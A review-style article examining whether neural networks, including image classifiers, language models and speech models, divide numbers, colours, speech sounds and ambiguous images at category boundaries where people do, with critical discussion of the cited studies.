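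Two features of these experiments could have weakened the link to the theory. First, the theory relies on noise, and an ordinary network has none after training. The researchers trained most of their networks with dropout, which randomly disrupts the units during learning. When they trained digit networks without it, the separation of categories still increased with depth, although slightly less steeply. Second, they measured distances between activity patterns as a substitute for Fisher information, which is difficult to compute in deep networks. In 2025 they computed Fisher information exactly for a network with independent noise in its last hidden layer, using a 31-image series from 4 to 9. After training, Fisher information peaked near the boundary, and its curve almost matched that of the simpler measure after rescaling.

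The increase with depth may also help explain why people tell sounds apart within a category better than the label-based formula of Liberman's group predicts. In a network, the layers before the final decision already exaggerate differences near the boundary but still retain differences within each category. If people compare stimuli using similar intermediate stages, their discrimination should peak at the boundary and still be above chance elsewhere. If a task let them use an earlier stage, the peak might disappear, which would fit the experiments where reducing memory load removed it. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal cite recordings of brain responses to a series of vowels, in which brainstem activity followed the sound continuously and later cortical activity followed the categories. They leave open which stage conscious perception depends on.

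### Numbers in language models

The image classifiers had learned the categories that the researchers tested. Large language models learn mainly to predict text, without specific training in sorting numbers by how many digits they have. Yet Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, found similar stretching between 9 and 10 and between 99 and 100.

Cacioli tested six models of 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters, including two versions of Llama 3 and one model each from the Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Phi families. Cacioli gave them sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed", with numbers from 4 to 20, then averaged each number's embeddings from four sentences at every layer and calculated the distances between these averages. Cacioli compared how well two formulas predicted the order of the distances. The continuous formula used the difference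 between the logarithms of the two numbers, because earlier work had found that language models represent size roughly on a logarithmic scale. The boundary formula used the same difference but added 1 if the numbers were on opposite sides of 10.

The formulas predict different distances between neighbouring numbers. Under the continuous formula, 8 and 9 are 0.12 apart and 9 and 10 are 0.11 apart. Under the boundary formula, the distance between 9 and 10 is 1.11, more than the 0.81 between 4 and 9.

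The boundary formula fitted better than the continuous one in all six models, at every layer Cacioli had chosen for the main test (15 to 23 per model). At 10, the average improvement in rank correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.09. The size of the step from 9 to 10, a more direct measure, was 1.4 to 2.3 times the average step between other neighbours. At 15, where no boundary should exist, the corresponding step was about average and the continuous formula fitted better.

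The boundary formula also fitted better than the continuous formula at every one of these layers for numbers around 100, with an average improvement of 0.16 to 0.48. Cacioli treats the larger improvement as a sign of a stronger boundary, but it is hard to compare with the improvement around 10. The numbers in the test around 100 ran only from 70 to 130, so their logarithms differed much less and the continuous formula fitted poorly. In one of the Llama models, the continuous formula's best correlation was 0.92 around 10 and 0.44 around 100, which left far more room for improvement around 100.

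A test with temperatures gave the opposite result. English speakers divide temperatures into hot and cold, and Cacioli placed that boundary at about 22°C. Adding a boundary there made the average fit worse in all six models. Cacioli concludes that a change in how the input is written is enough to produce the stretching, but that having a category in language is not. The temperature test is too narrow to establish the second claim in general, as Cacioli partly acknowledges. The boundary between "hot" and "cold" is vague and depends on context, and the study tested no sharper category. The temperatures also ran from −20 to 100°C, so they changed in sign and number of digits, and the effects of those changes could have hidden a weaker effect at 22°C.

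Cacioli also replaced the numbers with invented words such as "glorp" and "blicket". The words showed no consistent boundary effect without information about their order. When a preamble gave their order, a small effect appeared, with an average improvement of 0.004 to 0.017.

### Perception, or the way numbers are written?

In the human experiments, the physical steps along the continuum are equal, and the boundary comes from the observer. The step from 9 to 10 is the same numerical size as the others, but it also adds a written character and, for four of the six models, a token (one of the chunks in which language models receive text). Greater distances between inputs that themselves differ more are not evidence of categorical perception in the sense used for speech and colour.

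The Llama models complicate this explanation. In their vocabulary, 9 and 10 are each a single token, so the number of tokens doesn't change at the boundary, but both models still showed the stretching. Cacioli infers that the change in the number of characters is sufficient. But these models receive only an ID for each token, which doesn't indicate how many digits the token contains. The difference must therefore come largely from training, probably because one-digit and two-digit numbers occur in different contexts. Cacioli likewise suggests that the models acquire the boundary from patterns in text. The effect is therefore partly learned, though what the models learned concerns written numbers.

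The study's second claim is that a model's internal distances can be stretched at a category boundary even when the model can't report the category. Cacioli asked the five instruction-trained models to choose between two labels, such as "one digit" and "two digits". Gemma's answers switched sharply at 10 and Qwen's at 11 or 12. Llama, Mistral and Phi never switched consistently from one label to the other, even though their internal distances were stretched at 10. The sharpness of a model's answers also didn't predict how strong its stretching was, although six models are too few to establish much.

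The task itself may have caused some of these failures. Mistral strongly favoured one answer position whatever the number, which put its average over both orders near 50 per cent. Llama and Mistral picked the larger of two numbers at least 99.9 per cent of the time, so they had no general difficulty with numbers. A simple classifier that Cacioli fitted to Llama's embeddings perfectly separated numbers below 10 from the rest, which shows that the information was present in the network even if the forced choice did not draw it out.

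The models' accuracy was also too close to perfect to show a peak at the boundary. Cacioli instead measured their confidence, which was slightly higher for pairs on opposite sides of 10 in five of the six models. An intervention in one Llama model suggests that the most obvious stretching may not determine its answers. Shifting the model's activity along the direction that separates the two categories changed its confidence by 0.62 at layer 5, but by only 0.02 at layer 16, where the stretching was well developed.

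### Where the peak lies

If any efficient classifier should stretch the region around its boundary, finding this stretching in a network is weak evidence that the network divides stimuli as people do. The theory applies to whatever categories the training rewards. Harnad and colleagues chose to divide their lines between the fourth and the fifth, and the networks pulled the lines apart there. If they had chosen another division, a network that learned it would have had to separate the lines at that point instead.

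Training on labels from people does not guarantee that a network will put the boundary where people do, either. Suppose ducks and rabbits are equally common, and the best boundary between them is at 0.48 on a continuum from duck to rabbit, with a steepness of 25. If the training set contains three times as many rabbits as ducks, every image becomes more likely to be a rabbit, and the best boundary moves by ln(3)/25, to about 0.44. The peak in categorical information moves with it. A network could learn this boundary from correctly labelled pictures and still disagree with people about images between duck and rabbit.

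The invented person and classifier from the duck–rabbit example, with boundaries at 0.48 and 0.42, could likewise both show categorical perception. The classifier's categorical information peaks at 256 at its own boundary and falls to 114 at the person's boundary, where the person's curve peaks. A test that only checked whether each curve had a peak would miss this difference. Showing that the two share a boundary requires measuring its location for both on the same continuum.

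## Do models divide colours and speech sounds where people do?

Models often divide colours and consonants close to where people do. The match is weaker for colours that are poor examples of any category, and uneven for speech sounds whose category depends on the sounds around them. Colours and consonants are good test cases because psychologists have recorded for decades where people switch from one colour name or consonant to another.

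### Colour borders that stay in place

An image classifier trained on ImageNet labels objects, not colours, so its answers do not directly show where it divides green from blue. De Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, adapted a method from research on pigeons. In 1971, Wright and Cumming trained pigeons to match colours to one of three samples, then showed them new colours and noted the hues at which the birds switched between samples. The birds switched at similar hues even with different samples.

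De Vries and colleagues replaced the last layer of ResNet-18, an 18-layer classifier, which names objects, with one they trained to sort colours. They left the earlier layers unchanged. Each image contained the word "color" in a single hue on a grey background. The training hues came from four to nine narrow bands, evenly spaced around the hue circle, and each band was one class. Together the bands covered a fifth of the circle. The researchers then tested the network on hues from the whole circle to find where its answer switched from one band to the next.

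They did this 150 times for each number of bands, moving the bands slightly each time. Suppose one band is centred at 0 degrees on the hue circle (red) and the next at 60 (yellow). If the network represented hue evenly, the border between them would lie near 30 and move to about 40 when both bands moved by 10. If the network already grouped hues into categories, the border would stay where it was.

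Most borders stayed roughly in place, clustering at about seven points on the circle over the 900 runs. The researchers compared this pattern with two simulations, one in which the borders moved with the bands and one that used a network trained directly on the seven categories. The real results overlapped by 48 per cent with the first simulation and 74 per cent with the second, so the network's grouping of colours was largely but not purely categorical.

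A second method reused only the number of borders, seven, from the first. The researchers started with 100 random sets of seven borders. For each set, they briefly trained the network to give the same label to colours from both ends of each region, which should be easiest when both ends belong to the same category. They kept and recombined the sets that the network learned best. After 40 rounds, the borders had settled close to those from the first method, except between green and turquoise, where people also vary most.

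After the journal's reviewers objected that the first version of the paper described only the behaviour of a network, De Vries and colleagues gave a similar task to ten people, two of them co-authors. Each person saw a coloured ring on a tablet and tapped the most similar of seven coloured discs. Each did 1,225 trials, which combined 35 ring hues with 35 positions of the disc set on the hue circle. People's category borders also stayed largely in place when the discs changed. As in the network, the categories were narrow between red and yellow, and green was the widest.

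This is good evidence that the two layouts are similar, but it does not show how close the borders are. The researchers compared the network with people by looking at plots, and their statistical test on the human data showed only that the ten people agreed with one another.

The reviewers also asked whether the result was specific to one type of network. De Vries and colleagues repeated the experiment with deeper versions of ResNet and five other architectures. They told the reviewers that colour categories were prevalent in all of them, although they made an exception for VGG-19 in the published paper. They also agreed with the reviewers that they had overstated what the results implied about language, and weakened those claims.

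### How much language adds

A later study, *Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception* (Akbarinia, 2025), measured how closely models match human colour names. It used Munsell chips, a standard set of colour samples. Two earlier studies had together identified 209 chips that people call pink, red, orange, brown, yellow, green, blue or purple.

Akbarinia trained a simple classifier on a network's embeddings to pick the odd one out of four shapes, three of which had the same colour. The training colours were random, so the classifier learned nothing about colour names. The test sets had no correct answer. Two shapes had the colour of the chip being tested, and the other two had two different typical colours, such as red and orange. If the classifier picked the orange shape, that counted as a vote for calling the chip red. Akbarinia repeated this for all 28 pairs of the eight typical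 colours, and the colour with the most votes became the chip's category.

Networks trained on ImageNet matched the human names of up to 76 per cent of the chips. CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions, reached 89 per cent when Akbarinia tested its image layers in the same way. It reached 95 per cent when it also used its language component to choose the best of eight sentences such as "This is a red shape". Akbarinia summarises these results by saying that vision explains about 80 per cent of human colour categories and language explains the rest. Since CLIP's image layers did well in a test without words, Akbarinia argues that language influences how the categories develop, but that the resulting representation does not depend on it.

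The division between vision and language is less certain than these percentages suggest. As a baseline, Akbarinia assigned each chip to the nearest typical colour in RGB, the red, green and blue values that networks receive as input. This matched 68 per cent of the names. The better of the two ImageNet networks improved on it by 8 percentage points, or about 17 chips, and the other equalled it. The test also supplied the centre of every human category, so it measured only where the borders fell. However, the networks clearly did better when Akbarinia counted only answers above a 90 per cent confidence threshold. The baseline dropped to a third, while the networks' scores changed little.

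CLIP also learned from different images, so captions may not explain all of the 13-point gap between its image layers and the best ImageNet network. Separating the two influences would require training networks on the same images with and without captions.

A further comparison used data on how consistently British and German adults name colours. The two groups' data correlated at 0.67, a rough noise ceiling. CLIP came close to this, correlating with the human data at 0.65 in its language layers and up to 0.63 in its image layers. The ImageNet networks reached only 0.35.

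### Typical colours and borderline ones

The 209 chips leave out many of the colours that people find hardest to name. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range by asking six models that answer questions about images for one-word names for 330 Munsell chips. On 111 typical chips, the models gave the same name as people 83 to 100 per cent of the time. On the full set, this fell to between 64 and 83 per cent.

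One model, GLM4.1V, named all 111 typical chips as people do but matched only about 77 per cent of the full set. The reference for the full set was two mathematical models fitted to human naming data. If these reference models agree with people on the typical chips, GLM4.1V matched them on roughly 65 per cent of the other 219. Akbarinia puts the reference models' agreement with human names at about 98 and 92 per cent, but these figures cover only chips with established names. Some of the drop could therefore come from errors in the reference models, although differently placed colour borders would also produce a drop.

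In their main experiment, Gomez-Villa and colleagues asked the models what they would call each of 957 colours, with no limit on the words, and collected 100 answers per colour from each model. Twenty-one terms were common to all the models and made up 68 per cent of the answers. The models differed in how finely they divided colours. GLM4.1V called a wide range of samples "blue", whereas Qwen2.5 split them into "light blue", "blue" and "dark blue". Qwen2.5 was also less consistent, and often gave the same sample different names.

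The researchers then repeated the experiment in nine other languages. The models shared 22 terms in Chinese, but only 13 in Spanish and six or seven in French, Italian and Portuguese. Gomez-Villa and colleagues attribute this to unequal amounts of training data, since related languages should otherwise give similar results. The count includes only terms that every model used, so a single model with poor Italian could lower it. A more controlled comparison used four sizes of the InternVL model with the same image-processing component but different language components. Their colour vocabularies differed noticeably, which suggests that a model's colour names depend on more than its image processing.

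Single names also don't show that a colour near a border can belong partly to two categories. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) compared 11 image networks with a model of human colour naming that draws on a survey of 2,496 people. The naming model gives every colour a degree of membership in each of 86 categories, so a colour might be mostly red and partly dark red. The study checked whether pairs of colour chips with similar memberships also had similar embeddings in the networks.

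Similar colours usually share categories, so a network could score well on this test just by representing how far apart colours are. To remove that contribution, Igali and Shamoi calculated a partial correlation:

partial correlation = (r_nc − r_nd × r_cd) / √((1 − r_nd²)(1 − r_cd²))

Here r_nc is the correlation between the network and the human categories, r_nd between the network and ordinary colour distance, and r_cd between the categories and colour distance. If r_nc were 0.67 and the other two were both 0.6, the partial correlation would be 0.48.

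The highest scores came from two masked autoencoders, networks that learn to fill in hidden parts of images without labels or captions. With the chips' colours shown on shaded spheres, both had a raw correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.58 for the best of the others. Their partial correlations were about 0.46, compared with at most 0.28 for the others. But when the researchers clustered the embeddings and compared the clusters with the human categories, all 11 networks scored similarly, between 0.27 and 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

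The ranking of networks depends on the measure. CLIP came closest to human colour names in Akbarinia's study but trailed the masked autoencoders in Igali and Shamoi's. They also cite Wickramanayaka and Oizumi's comparison of 16 networks, in which CLIP came closest to people's judgements of how similar colours look. Igali and Shamoi do not conclude that training a network to fill in images causes the closer match, because their 11 networks also differ in training data and size.

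### Consonants in people, chinchillas and small networks

Voice onset time, the delay before the vocal cords start to vibrate, separates "b" from "p", "d" from "t" and "g" from "k". The boundary comes later for consonants made further back in the mouth. It is earliest for "ba"–"pa", made with the lips, later for "da"–"ta", made with the front of the tongue, and latest for "ga"–"ka", made with the back of the tongue. This is a demanding test for a model, because one that cut each continuum in half would put all three boundaries in the same place.

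Chinchillas divide some speech sounds much as people do. Kuhl and Miller (1978) trained four chinchillas to respond differently to syllables with voice onset times of 0 and 80 milliseconds, then played them the sounds in between. Four people labelled the same sounds. The boundaries shifted with the type of consonant in much the same way for both species, although only two of the chinchillas heard the "ba"–"pa" and "ga"–"ka" series.

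In 2000, researchers at the University of Southampton gave neural networks the same task. Most of the earlier models they reviewed had learned artificial stimuli, such as the lines sorted into short and long. Those models' boundaries fell either where the training labels put them or in the middle of the continuum, so researchers could learn little from their locations. The Southampton networks were trained only on the two ends of each series of synthetic syllables, so the training did not specify where the boundary should fall.

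The researchers passed each syllable through a simulation of the ear, which calculated when 128 auditory nerve fibres would fire. They counted the firings in 192 blocks of time and frequency and fed these counts into a network with two hidden units. They trained a separate network for each type of consonant and averaged the results of seven training runs. The table gives the boundaries in milliseconds.

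| | "ba"–"pa" | "da"–"ta" | "ga"–"ka" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 26.8 | 35.2 | 42.3 |
| Chinchillas | 23.3 | 33.3 | 42.5 |
| Networks | 20.9 | 32.8 | 41.6 |

The networks' boundaries were in the same order as people's, but 5.9, 2.4 and 0.7 milliseconds earlier than the human averages. Individual people's boundaries for "da"–"ta" ranged from 29.9 to 42.0 milliseconds, and the networks' average fell within that range. Only their "ba"–"pa" average fell below the human range, which started at 21.3 milliseconds. The researchers suspected that the way the "ba"–"pa" syllables had been synthesised caused this difference.

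An older type of network also put the three boundaries in the right order, but it put them 5 to 10 milliseconds too early and switched labels too abruptly. When the researchers trained it on the ends of a continuum of made-up number patterns, it put the boundary exactly in the middle, so the speech sounds must contain something that shifts the boundary away from the midpoint.

These results are limited because the researchers needed three networks for the three types of consonant, whereas people label them all with a single auditory system. A single network easily learned the ends of all three series, but it did not put the boundaries between them in the right places.

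### When neighbouring sounds move the boundary

People also shift their boundaries depending on the surrounding sounds. English words can begin with "tr" but not "tl", and with "sl" but not "sr". Massaro and Cohen found that listeners tend to hear a sound between "l" and "r" as "r" after a "t" and as "l" after an "s".

In *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*, de Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2024) looked for the same shift in the speech model wav2vec 2.0. In pre-training, the model learns from unlabelled recordings by predicting hidden stretches of sound. Developers can then fine-tune it on transcribed recordings to convert speech to text. The researchers synthesised 11-step series from "l" to "r", numbered 0 to 10, in two voices, and put different consonants in front.

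The fine-tuned model outputs letters, so the researchers could compare its probabilities for "L" and "R". The pre-trained model has no such output. For this reason they also compared each sound's embedding with the embeddings of the clear "l" and "r" at the ends of the series:

similarity to "r" = 1 − distance to "r" / (distance to "r" + distance to "l")

If an ambiguous sound is 0.2 from the clear "r" and 0.3 from the clear "l", its similarity to "r" is 0.6. Since this is above 0.5, the sound counts as an "r".

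The fine-tuned model switched to "r" at step 4 after a "t" and at step 6 after an "s". The pre-trained model showed a smaller shift in the same direction. An untrained network and one trained on sounds other than speech showed no clear shift, so the effect probably came from exposure to English. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema compared the model with published findings and did not play their own sounds to listeners. The model therefore shifts in the same direction as people, but the comparison does not show whether the size of the shift or the boundaries themselves match.

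A test with Mandarin tones was less favourable. Mandarin distinguishes words by pitch: tone 3 is low, while tone 4 starts high and falls. Tone 3 also starts high when it follows a syllable that ends high, which makes it resemble tone 4. Listeners compensate for this, so they tend to hear an ambiguous syllable as tone 3 after a high ending and as tone 4 after a low one. Their answers for the syllable on its own fall in between.

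Kirby, Krehan and Gubian (2026), in *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models*, tested two Mandarin versions of wav2vec 2.0 for this compensation. They used recordings of 40 speakers to make about 13,700 series of syllables, each running from tone 4 to tone 3 in 14 steps. They presented the syllables alone or after another syllable and compared the results with an earlier experiment on people. The embeddings of the version with only pre-training showed no compensation at any layer. The version fine-tuned on 178 hours of transcribed speech showed small shifts, but their pattern differed from people's. A preceding syllable with tone 2, which ends high, had much the same effect as one with tone 4, which ends low, whereas people respond to the two in opposite ways.

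Kirby and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the tone from the embeddings. The classifiers showed some compensation with both versions and came closest to people at the eighth layer of the fine-tuned one. But on isolated syllables, neither version produced the usual S-shaped curve, so there was no clear boundary to compare with the human one. With the fine-tuned version, the classifiers strongly favoured tone 4 whatever the pitch. This may be partly due to the method, because the classifiers had learned from syllables in whole sentences and then had to label isolated ones.

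The two studies may disagree because they tested different skills. Training a model to predict hidden sound rewards it directly for learning which consonants follow one another. Pitch is harder to interpret because it also varies with the speaker's range and the sentence's intonation, and Kirby and colleagues suggest that these influences could obscure the effect of the preceding tone.

Human boundaries also depend on a person's native language, as the comparison of Thai and English speakers showed. Models do not reliably reproduce this effect. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) describes earlier work in which wav2vec 2.0 and a similar model, HuBERT, showed no native-language effect when telling speech sounds apart. Another model, CPC, did become worse at distinguishing sounds absent from its training language, but only when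 it was trained on clean recordings, not on noisy recordings of adults talking to children, which are closer to what infants hear.

Some tests of speech models don't measure where the boundary falls. *Sylber* (2024) describes one that uses series of sounds between two rhyming words and scores how sharply a model's embeddings change from one word to the other.

### Signal, training task or human labels?

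Some of the agreement comes from the distribution of colours in photographs. De Vries and colleagues took the most vivid colours from about 535,000 ImageNet photographs and used a standard algorithm to sort their hues into seven clusters. Many of the borders between clusters fell near the network's borders, even though the clustering used no neural network or object labels. The two sets of borders did not line up exactly, so the distribution of colours explains only part of the result.

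In speech, the way the ear processes sound also affects where the boundary falls. When the Southampton group replaced the simulated ear with a standard frequency analysis, the boundary no longer moved correctly with the type of consonant. Chinchillas show a similar pattern to people despite having no speech, which also points to hearing as a source of the human boundaries.

However, colour being useful for a network's task is not enough to produce human-like colour categories. De Vries and colleagues tested three further networks, and the results partly explain why colour categories emerge and under what circumstances. The first network had random weights and no training on photographs, and its borders were noisy, with only a slight tendency to stay in place. The second learned to recognise objects in images whose hues the researchers had shifted at random, so colour no longer helped to identify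 the object. It had no clear borders along the hue circle. The third learned from ImageNet photographs with their normal colours, but only had to separate natural scenes from man-made ones. Some of its borders stayed in place, but they did not divide the hue circle as people do.

Akbarinia tested the influence of the task more thoroughly, using 24 networks with the same architecture, each trained on a different task with the same set of about 4 million images, mostly of indoor scenes. The best network matched 82 per cent of human colour names and the worst 16 per cent, close to the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing among eight colours. Networks that classified objects or scenes did best, those that judged depth and other three-dimensional properties were in the middle, and those that found edges in the flat image were near chance. Because the images and architecture were the same, these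 differences must come largely from the task.

Akbarinia's results also count against a special role for object recognition, since several other tasks, including scene classification, produced human-like categories. This seems to conflict with the result from de Vries and colleagues' scene network, but that network made only a two-way distinction, which may have required less information about colour. The results also differ for the first stage of processing, where de Vries and colleagues found stable borders and Akbarinia found no categorical effect. However, the studies used different tests, and borders can stay in place without matching human colour names.

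The role of human labels is harder to isolate. People labelled the objects in the ImageNet photographs, so the network did learn from human categories of objects. De Vries and colleagues argue that colour categories can develop without colour names, since the network never has to communicate about colours directly. Two other results support this view. Networks trained to judge depth, which requires no names for objects or colours, still developed moderately human-like colour categories. The masked autoencoders, also trained without labels, came closest to people's graded categories.

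Labels and captions may still bring a model closer to people. CLIP matched colour names better than the ImageNet networks did, and fine-tuning on transcripts strengthened the shift between "l" and "r". For Mandarin tones, the embeddings showed compensation only after fine-tuning. The evidence for an effect of labels is stronger in speech, because researchers could compare a model before and after it learned from transcripts. CLIP and the ImageNet networks differed in their training images as well as their captions.

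De Vries and colleagues propose training networks on images from different cultures and checking whether the networks' colour borders match local colour categories. If they matched even when the networks learned without captions, differences in what people see could explain some of the variation between languages. If the borders moved only when the networks also learned from captions in the local language, the words would be the more likely cause.

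## Do models and people divide ambiguous images at the same point?

When generated images change gradually from a duck to a rabbit, image classifiers switch to "rabbit" slightly earlier than people do. Part of the gap may come from the images and labels in the experiment. Other researchers have used networks to generate borderline or subtly altered images and asked people what they see. The results suggest that networks and people draw some boundaries in roughly the same place but others in different places, even when the networks are trained to resist small image changes.

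### From duck to rabbit

Hu and colleagues made their continuum with Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text. The program converts the text into an embedding, so the researchers could mix the embeddings of "a duck" and "a rabbit" in any proportion. At position 0.3, the mixture was 70 per cent duck and 30 per cent rabbit. They used five positions from 0.3 to 0.7 and six settings of the guidance scale, which controls how closely the program follows the text. They generated ten images for each combination, 300 in total.

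Both people and classifiers started to favour "rabbit" before the mixture was half rabbit, so their boundaries were below 0.5. Hu and colleagues call the difference from 0.5 the bias. Across the six guidance settings, the average bias ranged from about −0.01 to −0.03 for the 19 people and from about −0.04 to −0.14 for the eight classifiers. In a second experiment, with 20 other people and a continuum from elephant to rabbit, the human boundary was also closer to the midpoint than most of the classifiers' boundaries, but the gap between people and classifiers was smaller. The table gives the boundaries averaged over the guidance settings.

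| | Duck to rabbit | Elephant to rabbit |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| AlexNet | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Seven other classifiers | 0.41 to 0.44 | 0.46 to 0.49 |

AlexNet, the oldest of the classifiers, was the only one to lean towards "elephant". The others gave similar results despite their different designs, and the results from CORnet-S, which its developers modelled on the brain's visual system, were no closer to people's than the rest. Hu and colleagues suggest that training data and objectives may matter more than design. Their experiment can't test this, because all eight classifiers were trained on the same task with the same photographs.

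At a guidance setting of 7.5, the human boundary was at 0.48 and the boundary for ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, was at 0.42. The earlier example used these values for its invented person and classifier. With the slopes Hu and colleagues report, people would call an image at 0.4 a rabbit about 12 per cent of the time and ResNet-50 would do so about 35 per cent of the time. At 0.5, the figures would be about 62 and 93 per cent. The experiment had no images between 0.4 and 0.5, where both boundaries lie, so their exact locations depend on the fitted curves.

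The gap for the duck-rabbit images also depended on the guidance setting used to make them. The classifiers' boundaries were 0.07 to 0.13 below the human one at the lowest setting and 0.02 to 0.06 below it at the highest.

Most classifiers also had steeper curves than people. In the duck–rabbit experiment, human sensitivity ranged from 3.9 to 6.8 across the guidance settings, while ResNet-50's ranged from 5.1 to 9.1. AlexNet was again an exception, with a shallower curve than people at the two highest settings. But 43 of the 54 sensitivity estimates in this experiment, including five of the six human ones, are above their own 95 per cent intervals. At a guidance setting of 7.5, for example, the human estimate is 6.37, with an interval of 4.38 to 5.90. An interval should normally contain its estimate, so the two were probably not calculated in the same way. The boundary estimates do not have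 this problem. The sensitivity intervals are still generally higher for classifiers than for people, which supports the direction of the difference but not its exact size.

### The midpoint and the labels

The position 0.5 is halfway between two text embeddings, but the resulting image may not look halfway between the two animals. If Stable Diffusion tends to produce slightly rabbit-like animals at 0.5, an unbiased observer would have a boundary below 0.5. People and classifiers both leaned towards "rabbit", which fits this explanation. People's boundary is therefore not more correct just because it was closer to 0.5. The gap between people and classifiers is more meaningful, since both judged the same images.

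Some of that gap may come from the labels. People could call any kind of duck a "duck", but the classifiers' two duck labels covered only drakes (male ducks) and one species of merganser. Their three rabbit labels were broader. If a generated duck fitted neither duck label, the classifiers might have assigned much of the probability to other birds, which the researchers' calculation ignored. That would have left "duck" with a low probability compared with "rabbit" and moved the boundary towards the duck end.

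The narrowness of the duck labels is a more plausible cause of the gap than the larger number of rabbit labels. Hu and colleagues averaged the probabilities instead of adding them, so the number of labels does not explain the gap by itself. ImageNet also has two elephant labels, but these are the African and Indian elephants, which together cover nearly every elephant a person might picture. The smaller gap on the elephant continuum fits this explanation, although elephants and ducks differ in many other ways.

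Hu and colleagues ruled out one simple explanation, that the classifiers could not recognise generated animals. They tested 120 images made from the pure "duck" and "rabbit" prompts. Seven classifiers labelled all of them correctly and AlexNet missed one. The labels therefore work for clear cases, but the classifiers could still label an image with weaker signs of a duck as a rabbit because the rabbit labels are broader. To check this, researchers could retrain each classifier's last layer on many kinds of ducks and rabbits, with one label for each animal, and measure the boundary again.

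Blending two photographs pixel by pixel gives a more literal midpoint. Mixup, a common way of training classifiers, uses such blends and assumes that their labels should mix in the same proportion:

blended image = λ × first image + (1 − λ) × second image

blended label = λ × first label + (1 − λ) × second label

If λ is 0.7 and the images show a cat and a truck, the network learns that the blend is 70 per cent cat and 30 per cent truck. *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* (Collins, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people see blends this way. It used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories.

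In the first experiment, 70 people saw blends of 249 pairs of photographs in steps of 10 per cent. They picked the blend they thought 100 other people would be most likely to see as an equal mixture. The average choice was close to the true 50/50 blend, but for 101 pairs, the chosen blend was at least 15 percentage points away from it in at least one version of the task. For nine pairs, this happened in every version.

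In the second experiment, 81 people estimated the proportions in 2,070 blends. Their median estimates followed a roughly S-shaped curve rather than the straight line that mixup assumes. The median was again about right for equal blends, but estimates for particular images could be far off. People judged one equal blend of a bird and a cat to be 99 per cent bird, and one of a car and a bird to be 87 per cent car. They were least confident about equal blends, averaging 0.63, compared with 0.79 for blends that were 90 per cent one image.

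These results do not measure a category boundary directly. Collins and colleagues told people which two categories each blend contained and asked about proportions, so people could reason about how the image had been made. In a follow-up, eight people could assign probability to any category, and they sometimes chose one that was in neither photograph. The photographs were also so small that some were hard to recognise even before blending.

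The results show why an average boundary near the midpoint can be misleading. One blend may look almost entirely like a bird and another almost entirely like a cat, and averaging cancels them out. The same could happen with the duck–rabbit curves, which combine ten images at each position and guidance setting. A person and a classifier could have identical curves but disagree about which of the ten images are rabbits.

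### Images made on a network's boundary

Researchers can look for images near a network's category boundary and check whether people also disagree about them, rather than choosing a continuum in advance. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with handwritten digits in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*. They trained five classifiers, ranging from a simple logistic regression to a vision transformer, and a program that generated new digits.

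The researchers steered the program in two ways. In the first, it generated an image that one classifier found equally likely to be either of two digits, such as a 3 or a 7. In the second, it generated an image that one classifier confidently labelled 3 and another confidently labelled 7. This second kind of image lies between the two classifiers' boundaries, not on either one. To avoid meaningless scribbles, the researchers also had people judge whether images looked like digits, then trained a network on those judgments and used it to filter the images.

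Wei and colleagues collected answers from 246 people on 19,943 images. For almost 80 per cent of the images, at least four fifths of the answers named either of the two intended digits. People disagreed to some extent on more than half of the images and were close to unanimous on the rest. Wei and colleagues counted an image as dividing people if each intended digit received at least 10 per cent of the answers. This is a fairly weak standard, because each image had only about six answers, so five people answering "3" and one answering "7" would have been enough.

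The success rate varied widely between pairs of digits. More than 35 per cent of the images intended to fall between 1 and 7, or between 4 and 9, met the standard for dividing people, compared with less than 3 per cent of those intended to fall between 7 and 8. When two classifiers disagreed about an image, people chose the digit favoured by either of the two most successful classifiers nearly 60 per cent of the time, but chose the logistic regression's digit only about 20 per cent of the time.

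A classifier's uncertainty about an image was a poor guide to whether people would disagree about it. For one classifier, the correlation between its uncertainty and the spread of people's answers was only 0.08. This figure probably understates the relationship, because the researchers had selected images that were either borderline or controversial for the classifiers. After the classifier was trained further on people's answers, the correlation rose to 0.74 on images held back for testing. The images therefore contained the information needed to predict human disagreement, but the original classifier made little use of it.

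In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability on Facial Expressions*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to faces. They generated 1,678 faces that a classifier found ambiguous between two of six emotions, such as anger and fear. Sixty-six people viewed faces for 200 milliseconds each and chose an emotion for each one, giving about 13 answers per face. For nearly 80 per cent of the faces, more than 60 per cent of the answers named one of the two intended emotions. A face counted as dividing people only if each of the two emotions received more than a quarter of the answers, a stricter standard than the one for digits. Training one classifier on people's answers raised its correlation with human disagreement from 0.26 to 0.85.

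People also disagree about the expressions on ordinary faces and about badly written digits, so some of the disagreement could have had nothing to do with the classifier's boundary. A stronger test would compare the boundary images with equally unusual images that the classifier labels confidently. If people disagreed more about the boundary images, that would be better evidence that people and the classifier draw the boundary in the same place.

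### Small changes that alter what people see

A network's boundary can also lie very close to an ordinary photograph. Someone can then make an adversarial image by changing the photograph slightly, in a way calculated to make the network mislabel it. People usually still see the original object, so these images seem to show that networks and people have very different boundaries.

Researchers disagree about how complete that difference is. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often predict the label a machine would give to an image designed to fool it. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that the agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and images. People seemed to make educated guesses from features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible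 answers. When the researchers controlled for these factors, agreement fell almost to chance.

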